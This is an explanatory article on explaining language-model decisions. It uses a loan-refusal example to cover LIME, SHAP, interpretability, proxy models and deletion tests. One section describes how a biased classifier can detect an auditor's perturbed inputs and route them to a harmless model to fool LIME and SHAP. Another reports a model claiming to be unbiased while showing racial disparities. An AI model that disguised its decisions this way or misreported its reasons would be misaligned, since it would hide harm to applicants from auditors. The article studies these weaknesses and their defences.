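# Explaining language models, and what smaller and simpler models add

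## What does it mean to explain a language model's decision?

Explainability research tries to show people why an artificial intelligence model gave a particular answer. Language models are the hardest to explain at present. They are neural networks trained to predict text, which can then answer questions, classify documents and carry out tasks. Even the engineers who train a language model cannot tell why it gave an answer just by inspecting it. Much of the research therefore uses a second, smaller or simpler model, in the hope that people can understand it and learn from it about the first.

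Suppose a lender gives a language model a short text listing an applicant's income, debts, credit grade and the amount he wants to borrow, and asks how likely he is to repay. The model's estimate is too low, so the lender turns him down. Current practice is similar. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks let AI tools score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

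Several people may now ask why the model made this recommendation, each for a different reason. The developer who maintains the model wants to know how it treats applicants in general, since a fault that hurt this application could hurt thousands of others. The applicant wants to know what he could change in his own file. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) introduced an explanation toolkit from IBM and worked through a nearly identical case, and *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a demonstration based on that case. In the demonstration, the data scientist gets a readable model of the overall behaviour, the loan officer sees earlier customers with similar profiles and whether they repaid, and the customer gets a justification of his own result.

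In most jurisdictions, applicants who are refused credit have a right to know why. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit scoring, points out that this gives the regulator an interest in whether the stated reason was the one that led to the refusal. "Your debts are too high for your income" may satisfy the applicant, but the regulator still has to find out whether debt affected the decision.

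### From text to a decision

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer contains an attention step: for every token the network computes a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on, then adds up their numbers in those proportions. In this way the numbers for "income" can pick up the "48,000" that stands beside it. After the last layer the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

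P(next token is w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. The loan decision consists of the few steps where "deny" gets a higher probability than "approve", or the few that generate the digits of a repayment probability.

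Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers that determine these computations. Developers run the network on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody assigns meanings to individual parameters, such as making one stand for debt and another for income.

Having a model's parameters is not enough to explain its decisions. Anyone can download Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters, and have everything that determines its answers. The network needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token it processes, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 285 years for a single token. At the end, she would have reproduced the model's output but still not know the reason for it. An explanation has to describe the computation in terms that people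 use, such as income and debt, and the parameters are not labelled in those terms.

### What "interpretable" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that researchers were using "interpretability" for several different properties, and that a claim about it means little until its author says which property they mean. He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a model without necessarily showing how it works.

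Lipton then divided transparency into three properties. For example, a lender's scorecard might add points for income and subtract points for late payments. A loan officer can work through the whole calculation by hand (simulatability), each line of the card has its own meaning (decomposability), and the lender may be able to prove that the fitting procedure always settles on the same card (algorithmic transparency). A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear formula with thousands of terms keeps its mathematical guarantees, but nobody can hold it in mind. Even a short formula can mislead, because its weights depend on which other variables the modeller included. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the formula also includes old age.

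Researchers who test explanations on people use "simulatability" in a looser sense that is easier to measure. They use it to mean how well an observer can predict a model's output, with or without an explanation. The loan officer passes this test if she can predict which applications the model will refuse, even if she can't do the arithmetic.

A second distinction is between local explanations, which cover one decision, and global explanations, which cover the model's behaviour as a whole. The two can differ without either being wrong. Slightly higher debts may change the decision for an applicant on a middling income but not for a high earner, so "debt decided it" can be true of one application and useless as a description of the model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warned that most methods of the time would at best be "locally reliable but globally misleading". The focus on single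 decisions has lasted. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tabulated 24 explanation methods for language models, and 19 of them are purely local, which suits the applicant better than the developer or the regulator.

A post hoc explanation comes after training, for a model that nobody designed to be readable. The scorecard is readable by design and needs no such explanation, because the card is the model. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for building its scores with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. All 24 methods in the table either examine a finished model or prompt it to write out reasons along with its answer, and none is a language model whose workings a person can read.

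When an explanation is separate from the model, it can misdescribe how the model reached its decision. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its result, and plausible if its audience finds it understandable and convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, gave three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and asked each whether a borrower's debt-to-income ratio helps or hurts. All three answered that it hurts. The researchers then measured the effect with SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction by swapping feature values in and out. In Gemma-2-9B, high debt ratios appeared to raise the predicted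 chance of repayment, contrary to the model's answer.

An applicant told that his debts had counted against him would have found this sensible, but for Gemma it may have been false. This is uncertain because SHAP is itself an estimate, here from 250 loans, and because the prompt asked how the feature would affect an application, not how it affected the model's own output. A model could therefore give a fair answer about lending and still fail the comparison. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used a similar prompt with four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and found agreement on between 3 and 8 of 12 loan features, where guessing among the three permitted answers would get about 4.

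In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications. Its answer was that it relied on objective criteria and took no account of personal characteristics. They then gave language models real mortgage applications, varying only the applicant's stated race. Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than white applicants for the same approval rate. The researchers used the task as a test bed and do not expect lenders to underwrite mortgages with an off-the-shelf model. No single refusal letter would have revealed the pattern, which was found by comparing many applications in versions that differed only in race.

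Lipton warned that tuning post hoc explanations to please an audience may produce misleading but plausible ones, and he compared this with admissions officers who describe discrimination as a search for "leadership". Language models increase this risk because they write well. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* discusses systems that turn SHAP scores into prose, since neither a loan officer nor an applicant would read the scores themselves. It observes that fluency can make an ungrounded rationale more persuasive than the correct one.

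### Three meanings of "simpler"

People who propose a simpler model as the remedy can mean at least three things. They may mean a model with fewer parameters, such as Llama-3.2-3B, which has a third as many as Gemma-2-9B. They may mean a rule that a person can read, like the scorecard. Or they may mean a network with fewer connections, where most weights are zero and each unit takes input from only a few others, so a researcher might be able to trace the path from "debt" to "deny".

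None of these guarantees the others. At one multiplication a second, computing one token with the three-billion-parameter model still takes 95 years. A network with few connections can have many units. Lipton argued that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees could be less transparent than a comparatively compact neural network.

Credit research shows how easily these meanings are confused. AlMarri and colleagues compared their language models with LightGBM, a program that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and described it as a transparent and interpretable baseline. Their settings allowed up to 10,000 trees with as many as 63 end points each. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* classifies the same family of models as accurate systems that need post hoc explanation, and counts logistic regression as the interpretable choice. By Lipton's test, which is whether a person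 could work through the calculation by hand, the second classification is clearly right. LightGBM is tiny next to a language model, and a person can read any one of its trees, but not the whole model.

### Four uses for a simpler model

A simpler model can be used in the loan case in four ways. The first is as a surrogate, which is fitted to imitate the target model, the one whose decisions need explaining. An analyst changes details of the refused application, records how the target model's output changes, and fits a short formula to the results. The analyst can read the formula and measure its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the target's on a stated set of inputs. Fidelity does not measure whether the outputs match for the same reasons.

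Researchers usually use a proxy, a cheaper language model that they explain in place of the target, to save money. In the LendingClub study, explaining each loan took about 440 runs of the language model, or about 110,000 runs for 250 loans, even with a version of SHAP that needs fewer runs. An analyst who pays for every query to a large commercial model might prefer to explain a small one instead, but must then assume that the result carries over to the large one.

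Researchers also study small models in their own right, looking for circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable task. They hope to learn something about language models in general, but the findings may not hold in a model hundreds of times larger. They don't claim that the small model made the lender's decision.

The last use of a simpler model is to replace the language model and make the lender's decisions itself. Some researchers hold that only readable models should make high-stakes decisions. In the LendingClub study, the simpler model, LightGBM, also predicted defaults better than the language models. Given one repaid loan and one defaulted loan at random, it ranked them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 67% for Gemma-2-9B, the best of the three language models. But LightGBM had trained on about 317,000 of these loans, while the language models were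 small ones from 2024 and had seen no examples. The result is therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. It also doesn't show that a readable model such as a scorecard would have done as well, because LightGBM is not readable.

### Where the field came from

Programs that explain their conclusions are older than language models. MYCIN, a 1970s research system for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. The list was faithful because the program reached its diagnoses by applying those rules. Neural networks don't work from hand-written rules, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from trained networks. The name "explainable AI", or XAI, spread in the second half of the 2010s with a programme of that name at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA wanted "glass box" models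 that a person working alongside them could understand.

Much of that decade's work concerned models that sort images or rows of a table into classes. Language models changed the problem because they write prose, so anyone can get a fluent reason for an output by asking for one. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) divides the newer work into local explanation of individual outputs and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings. Researchers first tried many of the methods in the survey by Palikhe and colleagues on BERT, GPT-2 and T5, which were released between 2018 and 2020. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, so a good part of the field's evidence comes from models that now count as small.

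### When the decision comes from a system

The loan case has so far assumed that one model reads one text and answers. Banks are moving away from that arrangement. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes a system at the bank TD that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. Suppose such an agent, a language model that uses tools over several steps, misreads a payslip and passes on an income lower than the real one to the model that scores the application. A perfectly faithful explanation of the scoring model's decision would be "income too low". That explanation would be true of the last step, but it wouldn't tell the applicant that the agent had misread the payslip.

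*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods made for single, static models are inadequate for agentic systems because early errors spread to later steps. *From Models to Systems* (Roth, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) says explanations should cover which tools a system used, how it used them, and how the results affected what it did next.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of explanation on 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent. GPT-5 read the logs and marked each run for six kinds of fault. The fault that stood out was losing track of the current state of affairs, which was marked in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. (The exact figures may be unreliable, because the percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, while the paper's accuracy table has 22 and 28.) The researchers then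 fitted a logistic regression to predict success from the six marks and applied SHAP to it. This ranked the faults sensibly across all the runs, but finding where a particular run had gone wrong required the logs. The comparison was somewhat unequal, since six yes-or-no marks don't record when anything happened. But a bank that keeps only the final inputs and the score lacks the same information, and no method applied to the scoring model afterwards will find the misread payslip.

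## Which parts of the input drove the answer, and how can a simple model show it?

The refused applicant's file holds perhaps forty words and numbers, and he may want to know which of them counted against him. An analyst can investigate this without looking inside the model, by altering the text and seeing how the estimate changes. Removing one word at a time is not enough, because a word's effect can depend on the words around it. In "no late payments", for example, deleting "no" changes the meaning in a very different way from deleting "late". LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods, therefore remove many words at once and fit a simple formula to the results. Both produce a feature attribution, a score for each part of the input that represents its contribution to the output.

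### LIME: a formula fitted around one text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Applied to the loan text, it works like this:

1. A program makes altered copies of the text by deleting words at random, a few from some copies and most from others. It records each copy as a row z of ones and zeros, with 1 for a word that is still there and 0 for one that is gone.
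2. It runs the target model on every copy and notes the output f(z), here the estimated probability of repayment.
3. It gives each copy a weight, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. With cosine distance and σ = 0.25, a copy that keeps nine words in ten gets a weight of about 0.96, and a copy that keeps one in ten gets less than 0.001.
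4. It fits a linear formula g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ by making the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]², as small as possible. Only a fixed number of words, often ten, may have a coefficient other than zero.
5. The analyst reads the coefficients. If "31,000" (the applicant's debts) has −0.12, its presence lowers the estimate by about 12 percentage points in texts close to this one.

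LIME's explanation is itself a simple model, a surrogate with ten terms, rather than a reason extracted from the target model. It can therefore be wrong in the way any fitted model can, for instance because a straight line doesn't suit the data. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged that if the target is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

Step 4 also needs the output to be a single number. A repayment probability already is one, but free text has to be given a score. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to measure how similar in meaning each new answer was to the original. The attribution then explains that similarity score. A deletion that changed "approve" to "do not approve" would reverse the decision, but the two answers could still score as similar. The paper used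 1,000 altered copies per explanation and estimated that explaining 50 inputs to OpenAI's GPT-4o would cost more than $100, which is why some people run these methods on a cheaper language model.

Ribeiro and his co-authors first tested LIME on decision trees and logistic regressions trained to sort book and DVD reviews. They restricted these models to at most ten words per review, so they knew in advance which words a correct explanation should name. LIME found over 90% of them. They also used LIME to find a flaw in a classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy. For one post, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

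The 90% figure is weaker evidence about language models than it seems, because the classifiers in that test used only which words were present and ignored their order. LIME's description of a text, a row of ones and zeros, therefore left out nothing they used. A language model also uses word order and context, which that description omits.

### SHAP and the words "not good"

LIME's weighting formula and its σ are rules of thumb, and a different choice can give different coefficients. To avoid such choices, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, considered all explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, and imposed three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A feature that is absent must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever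 other features are present, that feature's number must not fall. Only the Shapley values, which game theorists had devised to divide a team's winnings among its members, meet all three conditions.

Let F be the set of features and v(S) the model's output when only the features in S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

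The score for feature i is how much the output changes when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

Take a model that scores the sentiment of a phrase. It gives 0 to an empty text, −0.2 to "not", 0.8 to "good" and −0.6 to "not good". There are two orders in which to build the phrase:

| Order | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "good" arrives |
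|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| "good", then "not" | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The values add up to −0.6, the model's score for the phrase, as local accuracy requires. But someone who sees only −0.8 for "not" and 0.2 for "good" would conclude that the phrase contains one strongly negative word and one mildly positive word. They couldn't tell that "not" reverses "good", which is the most important fact about how this model treats the phrase.

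For a text of 30 words the formula covers more than a billion subsets, so nobody computes it in full. Lundberg and Lee showed that a linear regression with particular weights gives the same values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, runs that regression on a sample of subsets. It is therefore LIME with different weights, and its output is again a small linear model. The new weights force this model to match the language model's output exactly for the complete text and for the empty one.

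### How well does the formula fit?

Researchers usually measure a surrogate's fidelity as its expected mismatch with the target:

E_{z ∼ D(x)} [ L( f(z), g(z) ) ]

Here D(x) is a distribution over altered versions of the input x, and L is a measure of error such as the squared difference. A low value means high fidelity.

The result depends heavily on D. In the example, the SHAP formula predicts 0.2 for "good" alone and −0.8 for "not" alone, while the model gives 0.8 and −0.2. If D contains only the full phrase, the mismatch is zero. If D contains all four texts with equal weight, the mean squared error is 0.18, and the formula accounts for only about 31% of the variation in the model's scores. An ordinary regression on the same four texts has the same coefficients, −0.8 and 0.2, plus a constant of 0.3, and accounts for 65%. Two surrogates can therefore assign identical importance to every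 word and have very different fidelity, and a fidelity figure is hard to interpret unless its D is reported too.

The remaining error comes from the interaction between the two words. A formula with an added interaction term fits all four texts perfectly: −0.2 for "not", 0.8 for "good", and a further −1.2 when both are present. SHAP splits the −1.2 equally between the words, which is why "not" gets −0.8 and "good" gets 0.2.

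Adding such terms for longer texts takes a lot of computation, since a text of 1,000 words contains about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. Earlier methods that scored every interaction handled about 20 features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reached about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It rewrites the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each combination of words, and uses an error-correcting code, of the kind that recovers messages from noisy lines, to choose which words to mask. Decoding the results identifies the few large terms. In the paper's example, the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX identifies the double negative. Its formulas predicted the outputs of masked texts up to 20% better than single-word methods did. The tests used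 DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and a version of Llama with three billion parameters.

The paper's formula for the number of samples gives close to 40,000 runs of the model for a 1,000-word text. *ProxySPEX* (2025) cuts this to about a tenth at similar faithfulness. It first fits boosted decision trees, the family LightGBM belongs to, and then uses them to find the interactions.

These methods make the surrogate more accurate by making it more complex. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that complex combinations of words or phrases are still hard to interpret. It also notes a weakness in the evidence that SPEX agrees with human judgement. The annotators marked a set of supporting facts but not how those facts fit together, so their marks can't confirm that the model combined them in the way SPEX reported.

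### Gradients and attention

Anyone who has a model's parameters can get attributions with much less computation. Software can compute the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if each number in the list representing a token moved slightly. Some methods use the gradient's size directly, some multiply the gradient by the input, and Integrated Gradients averages it along a path from a blank input to the real one. Customers can't use these methods on a commercial model that they can only query.

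Attention weights take even less extra computation, because the network already produces them, and for a few years many researchers presented them as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace objected that they could often replace a trained network's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that choosing new weights separately for each input doesn't produce an alternative model, and that one explanation isn't false just because another exists. Both papers studied recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Researchers have mostly agreed with Jain and Wallace about raw attention weights. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), for example, describes attention-based methods as simple but often unreliable, and gradient and perturbation methods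 as giving stronger signals.

A gradient measures how the answer responds to a tiny change in the input, but a person who asks whether the debts mattered is asking about a large change, such as removing them from the application.

### Deletion tests

High fidelity shows that the surrogate matches the target on average over many altered texts. To check whether the words it ranks highest matter to the target, researchers usually delete them. The ranking scores well on comprehensiveness if deleting those words changes the target's output a lot, and on sufficiency if keeping only those words hardly changes it.

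Deleting words produces texts like "applicant 48,000 owes grade requests", which the model never saw in training. Its answer to such a fragment may be a reaction to the broken sentence and reveal little about how it processed the intact one. LIME and SHAP have the same problem because they rely entirely on the model's answers to altered inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input, and if training prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. Gradients fail the first condition, and deletion methods fail the second.

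Gentler tests have pitfalls too. In one, the tester sets the numbers for some words to zero at random, and words with higher importance scores are more likely to be kept. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can do well on this test by giving everything a high score, because more of the text is then kept. On film reviews, with a Llama model of eight billion parameters, random importance scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089.

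Huang and Chan then forced every method to keep the same expected share of words, and compared eight methods with random scores on that Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. All eight beat random scores on average sufficiency, though none was clearly best. On comprehensiveness, random scores matched or beat three of the eight on each model. The advantage over random scores appeared mainly when more than half the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need context to do the task at all or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Their comparison didn't include LIME or SHAP, and setting a word's numbers to zero still gives the model an input it never saw in training. Even with these limits, the results are a reason for caution about giving a customer a list of the three words that mattered most.

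When a model writes text, it may already know the answer, so deleting part of the input may not show whether the model relied on it. If the prompt includes a biography and the model has memorised the person's birthplace, deleting the sentence that gives the birthplace doesn't change the answer, even if the model would have used that sentence had it been left in. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that this limited the comprehensiveness scores of every method it tested on biographies.

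The model may also write out several reasoning steps before it answers, so a number in the prompt may affect the answer only through one of those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the steps instead of linking the answer directly to the prompt. On two models of eight billion parameters, this improved deletion scores in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average. The average gain on mathematics problems was 16%. These results are good evidence that the intermediate steps matter, though the tests also work by altering the input.

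Plain LIME fails on long documents. For a 6,000-word contract, it has to estimate thousands of coefficients, and 1,000 altered copies are far too few. In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 yes-or-no questions about contracts and scientific papers. LIME's rankings scored exactly 0 on a deletion test, meaning that removing the words it ranked highest had no measurable effect. The researchers then narrowed the search from paragraphs to sentences to words, and varied only the words that were left. On contracts, the scores rose to about 0.5 for both models. A bank that ran LIME with typical settings on a long loan agreement could therefore get a ranked list of words that was pure noise but looked the same as a good one.

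### When the methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different answers about the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods to a network that sorts news sentences by topic. For each sentence, they compared the 11 top-ranked words from two methods and counted how many appeared in the same position in both lists. For most pairs of methods, the share was under 10%. This measure is strict, since moving one word can shift all the others, but looser measures also showed severe disagreement. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent design, so the figures don't transfer directly to current language models. On photographs, however, where LIME and SHAP scored patches of the image, 95% of their top-ranked patches were the same.

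Krishna and her co-authors interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had met such disagreements in their own work. One had seen two explanations that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan denial.

Two methods can give the same word opposite signs and both be correct. In the phrase "not good", the Shapley value of "good" is 0.2, but a method that deletes one word at a time gives it −0.4, because deleting "good" raises the score from −0.6 to −0.2. Deletion measures the word's effect in this phrase, while the Shapley value averages that effect with the word's effect on its own. An applicant who wants to know what to change in his file needs the deletion figure, but he probably doesn't know that there is a choice.

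One response to the disagreement is to train the target model so that explanation methods agree about it more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This would spare analysts some confusion, but methods can agree and all be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP and several gradient methods on features inside a language model, where researchers could also change the features directly and measure the effects. Agreement among the methods did not correspond to agreement with the measured effects. A bank that runs three methods and trusts the results they share would therefore need some other check.

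### Making a biased classifier look innocent

A lender who wants to hide something can deliberately exploit the weakness of altered inputs, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed. The researchers started with classifiers that decided purely on a sensitive feature such as race or gender. They then trained a detector to tell real records from the altered ones that LIME and SHAP generate, which is easy because the altered ones look odd. The combined system sends real records to the biased classifier and altered records to a harmless one that uses some unrelated feature. An auditor who runs LIME or SHAP therefore mostly sees the harmless classifier's behavior, even though real people get biased decisions.

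The researchers tested this on records of Florida criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), data about crime in American communities, and data about 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often the harmless feature replaced the sensitive one as the top feature in the explanation. The last column shows how often the system designed to fool SHAP still made the same decision as the biased classifier on real records.

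| Data | Sensitive feature | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Biased decision kept (SHAP disguise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. The system disguised against LIME kept the biased decision every time. Against SHAP, the detector made more mistakes, and on the community data the disguised system disagreed with the biased classifier in a quarter of real cases. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment in *SHLIME* and got nearly identical results.

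One defence, from Carmichael and Scheirer's *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), compares the system's answer to each altered record with its answers to the most similar real records. If these often conflict, the auditor has reason to suspect a disguise, and she can discard the suspicious samples and recompute the explanation. On the same three datasets, this caught every attack with no false alarms, and race again ranked first in the explanations for the defendants. But for LIME, the method worked only with an alarm threshold between 0.11 and 0.12, and an auditor facing an unknown system wouldn't know where to set it. Other researchers have changed how LIME and SHAP generate altered records, so that the records look more like real ones and are harder to detect. Chauhan and colleagues multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, and the combined score resists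 cruder detectors for longer. They didn't test it against a detector built to defeat the combination.

All these experiments used small classifiers on tables of data, and the researchers wrote the biased rules themselves. The attack should work at least as well on text, since a sentence with half its words missing is easy to recognise. It would work less well against the method Bowen and colleagues used on mortgage applications, which changes only the stated race in each application. Both versions read like real applications, so a detector would be unlikely to send either to the harmless classifier.

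## Can a small language model stand in for a large one?

A lender who runs LIME on one refused application sends the target model about 1,000 altered copies of the text, so the explanation can cost hundreds of times as much as the decision. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu and colleagues propose explaining a cheaper language model, the proxy, in place of the target. When they ran their tests, OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-4o, while Alibaba charged $0.07 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a seven-billion-parameter open model that also runs on a single consumer graphics card. The lender would run LIME on Qwen, see which words lowered its estimate, and tell the applicant that the same words had lowered GPT-4o's. That explanation would be accurate only if the two models react the same way to changes in the text.

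### How alike are language models?

There is good evidence that language models give similar answers, including wrong ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 questions each, and another 71 on about 14,000. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their agreement is more informative when both are wrong. The models agreed substantially in those cases too. When two Llama models, one built on the other, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

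A proxy is usually much weaker than its target, though, and *Correlated Errors* found the closest agreement among accurate models. Liu and colleagues fitted LIME formulas to several models and checked how often each formula predicted GPT-4o's verdict, positive or negative, on altered sentences from film reviews:

| Model that LIME explained | How often its formula predicted GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
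| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% |

With two possible answers, random guessing would score 50%, so an explanation of the smallest model did worse than guessing. Above that size, the number of parameters was a poor guide to how well a model could stand in for the target. The 7B model did as well as one ten times larger, and Llama 70B did worse than Qwen 3B. A lender therefore has to test each candidate against the target.

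### Two checks before using a proxy

Liu and colleagues run one test for the whole task and another for each input.

1. **The task.** The analyst samples inputs on which the two models give the same answer. For each, she fits one formula to the target and one to the proxy, and measures how often each predicts the *target's* answers on altered copies. She then computes d = q_proxy − 0.9 × q_direct, where the q's are these two fidelities. If the direct formula is right on 92% of copies and the proxy's on 88%, d is 0.88 − 0.828 = 0.052. After every new input she works out a 99% confidence interval for the average of d. The proxy passes once the whole interval lies above zero. It fails if the interval falls below zero, or if 50 inputs don't settle the matter.
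2. **The input.** If the proxy passes, the analyst asks both models about each application. Where they give the same answer, she uses the proxy's explanation. Where they differ, she pays for LIME on the target.

Recomputing the interval after every input gives a poor proxy many chances to pass by luck, so the real error rate could be higher than the nominal 1%. This did little harm in the experiments. Of the proxies that passed, 98.9% reached 90% of direct fidelity, and the rest still averaged over 89%. If anything, the test was too strict, since with LIME it rejected roughly a fifth to a quarter of the proxies that were good enough.

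### What the lender saves

Let c be the cost of a proxy explanation as a fraction of a direct one, and a the share of inputs on which the models agree. The average cost per explanation, before the task test, is

a × c + (1 − a)

If c is 0.05 and the models agree on 90% of applications, this comes to 0.045 + 0.1 = 0.145, about one-seventh the cost of explaining the target every time. At 70% agreement it is 0.035 + 0.3 = 0.335, or about a third of the cost, and even a free proxy would only reduce it to 0.3. Once the proxy is reasonably cheap, a lender gains far more from one that agrees with the target more often than from a cheaper one.

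The task test also costs money, because it may need direct explanations of up to 50 inputs. A lender with only 50 refusals to explain might save nothing. With 1,000 refusals, the test adds at most 5% of the cost of a direct explanation to the average cost per refusal, which reduces the saving from 7-fold to 5-fold.

Liu and colleagues tried the scheme with LIME and Kernel SHAP on 12 models, from Qwen 0.5B to DeepSeek V3 with 685 billion parameters. The tasks were 2,210 film-review sentences, 1,321 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and 200 questions from Natural Questions that call for a short written answer. The table shows how many times cheaper LIME became, averaged over the proxies that passed and with the cost of the test included:

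| Target | Film reviews | MMLU | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.74 | 3.41 | 5.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.50 | 1.83 | 3.65 |

The saving on MMLU is probably low because small models get more exam questions wrong and so disagree with GPT-4o more often. The second row shows how much the case for proxies depends on prices. OpenAI charged about a seventeenth as much for GPT-4o mini as for GPT-4o, and for MMLU a proxy cut the bill by less than half.

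The researchers also tested whether the explanations were useful on GPT-4o itself. People often put worked examples in a prompt, and each one adds to the cost of every query. The researchers used Kernel SHAP scores to delete the least important examples first, for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. On chemistry questions, they could delete 41.0% of the examples using scores from a proxy, compared with 49.2% using scores computed on GPT-4o itself and 29.0% by deleting at random. Across all eight tasks, proxy scores achieved on average 92% of the compression that GPT-4o's own scores did. Random deletion also removes many examples, so a fairer measure is the gain over random deletion, and proxy scores achieved about two thirds of the gain that GPT-4o's own scores did. In a second experiment, the researchers planted harmful examples in the prompt and removed those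 with negative scores. On film reviews, GPT-4o's accuracy recovered to 94.0% with proxy scores and 94.2% with its own, compared with 87.1% with random deletion.

These two experiments are the paper's best evidence, because the researchers changed GPT-4o's input and measured what it did. But they concern whole examples within a prompt, while an applicant wants to know about single facts in his file.

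### The same answer for different reasons

A proxy that passes both checks can still give an applicant the wrong reason. The task test measures only average fidelity, so a proxy that matches direct LIME on nine applications in ten and reaches half its fidelity on the tenth passes with an average of 95%. The second check may also miss the problem, because both models may refuse the tenth application for different reasons, GPT-4o because of the credit grade and the proxy because of the debts. If the applicant then paid off his debts and applied again, GPT-4o would still refuse him.

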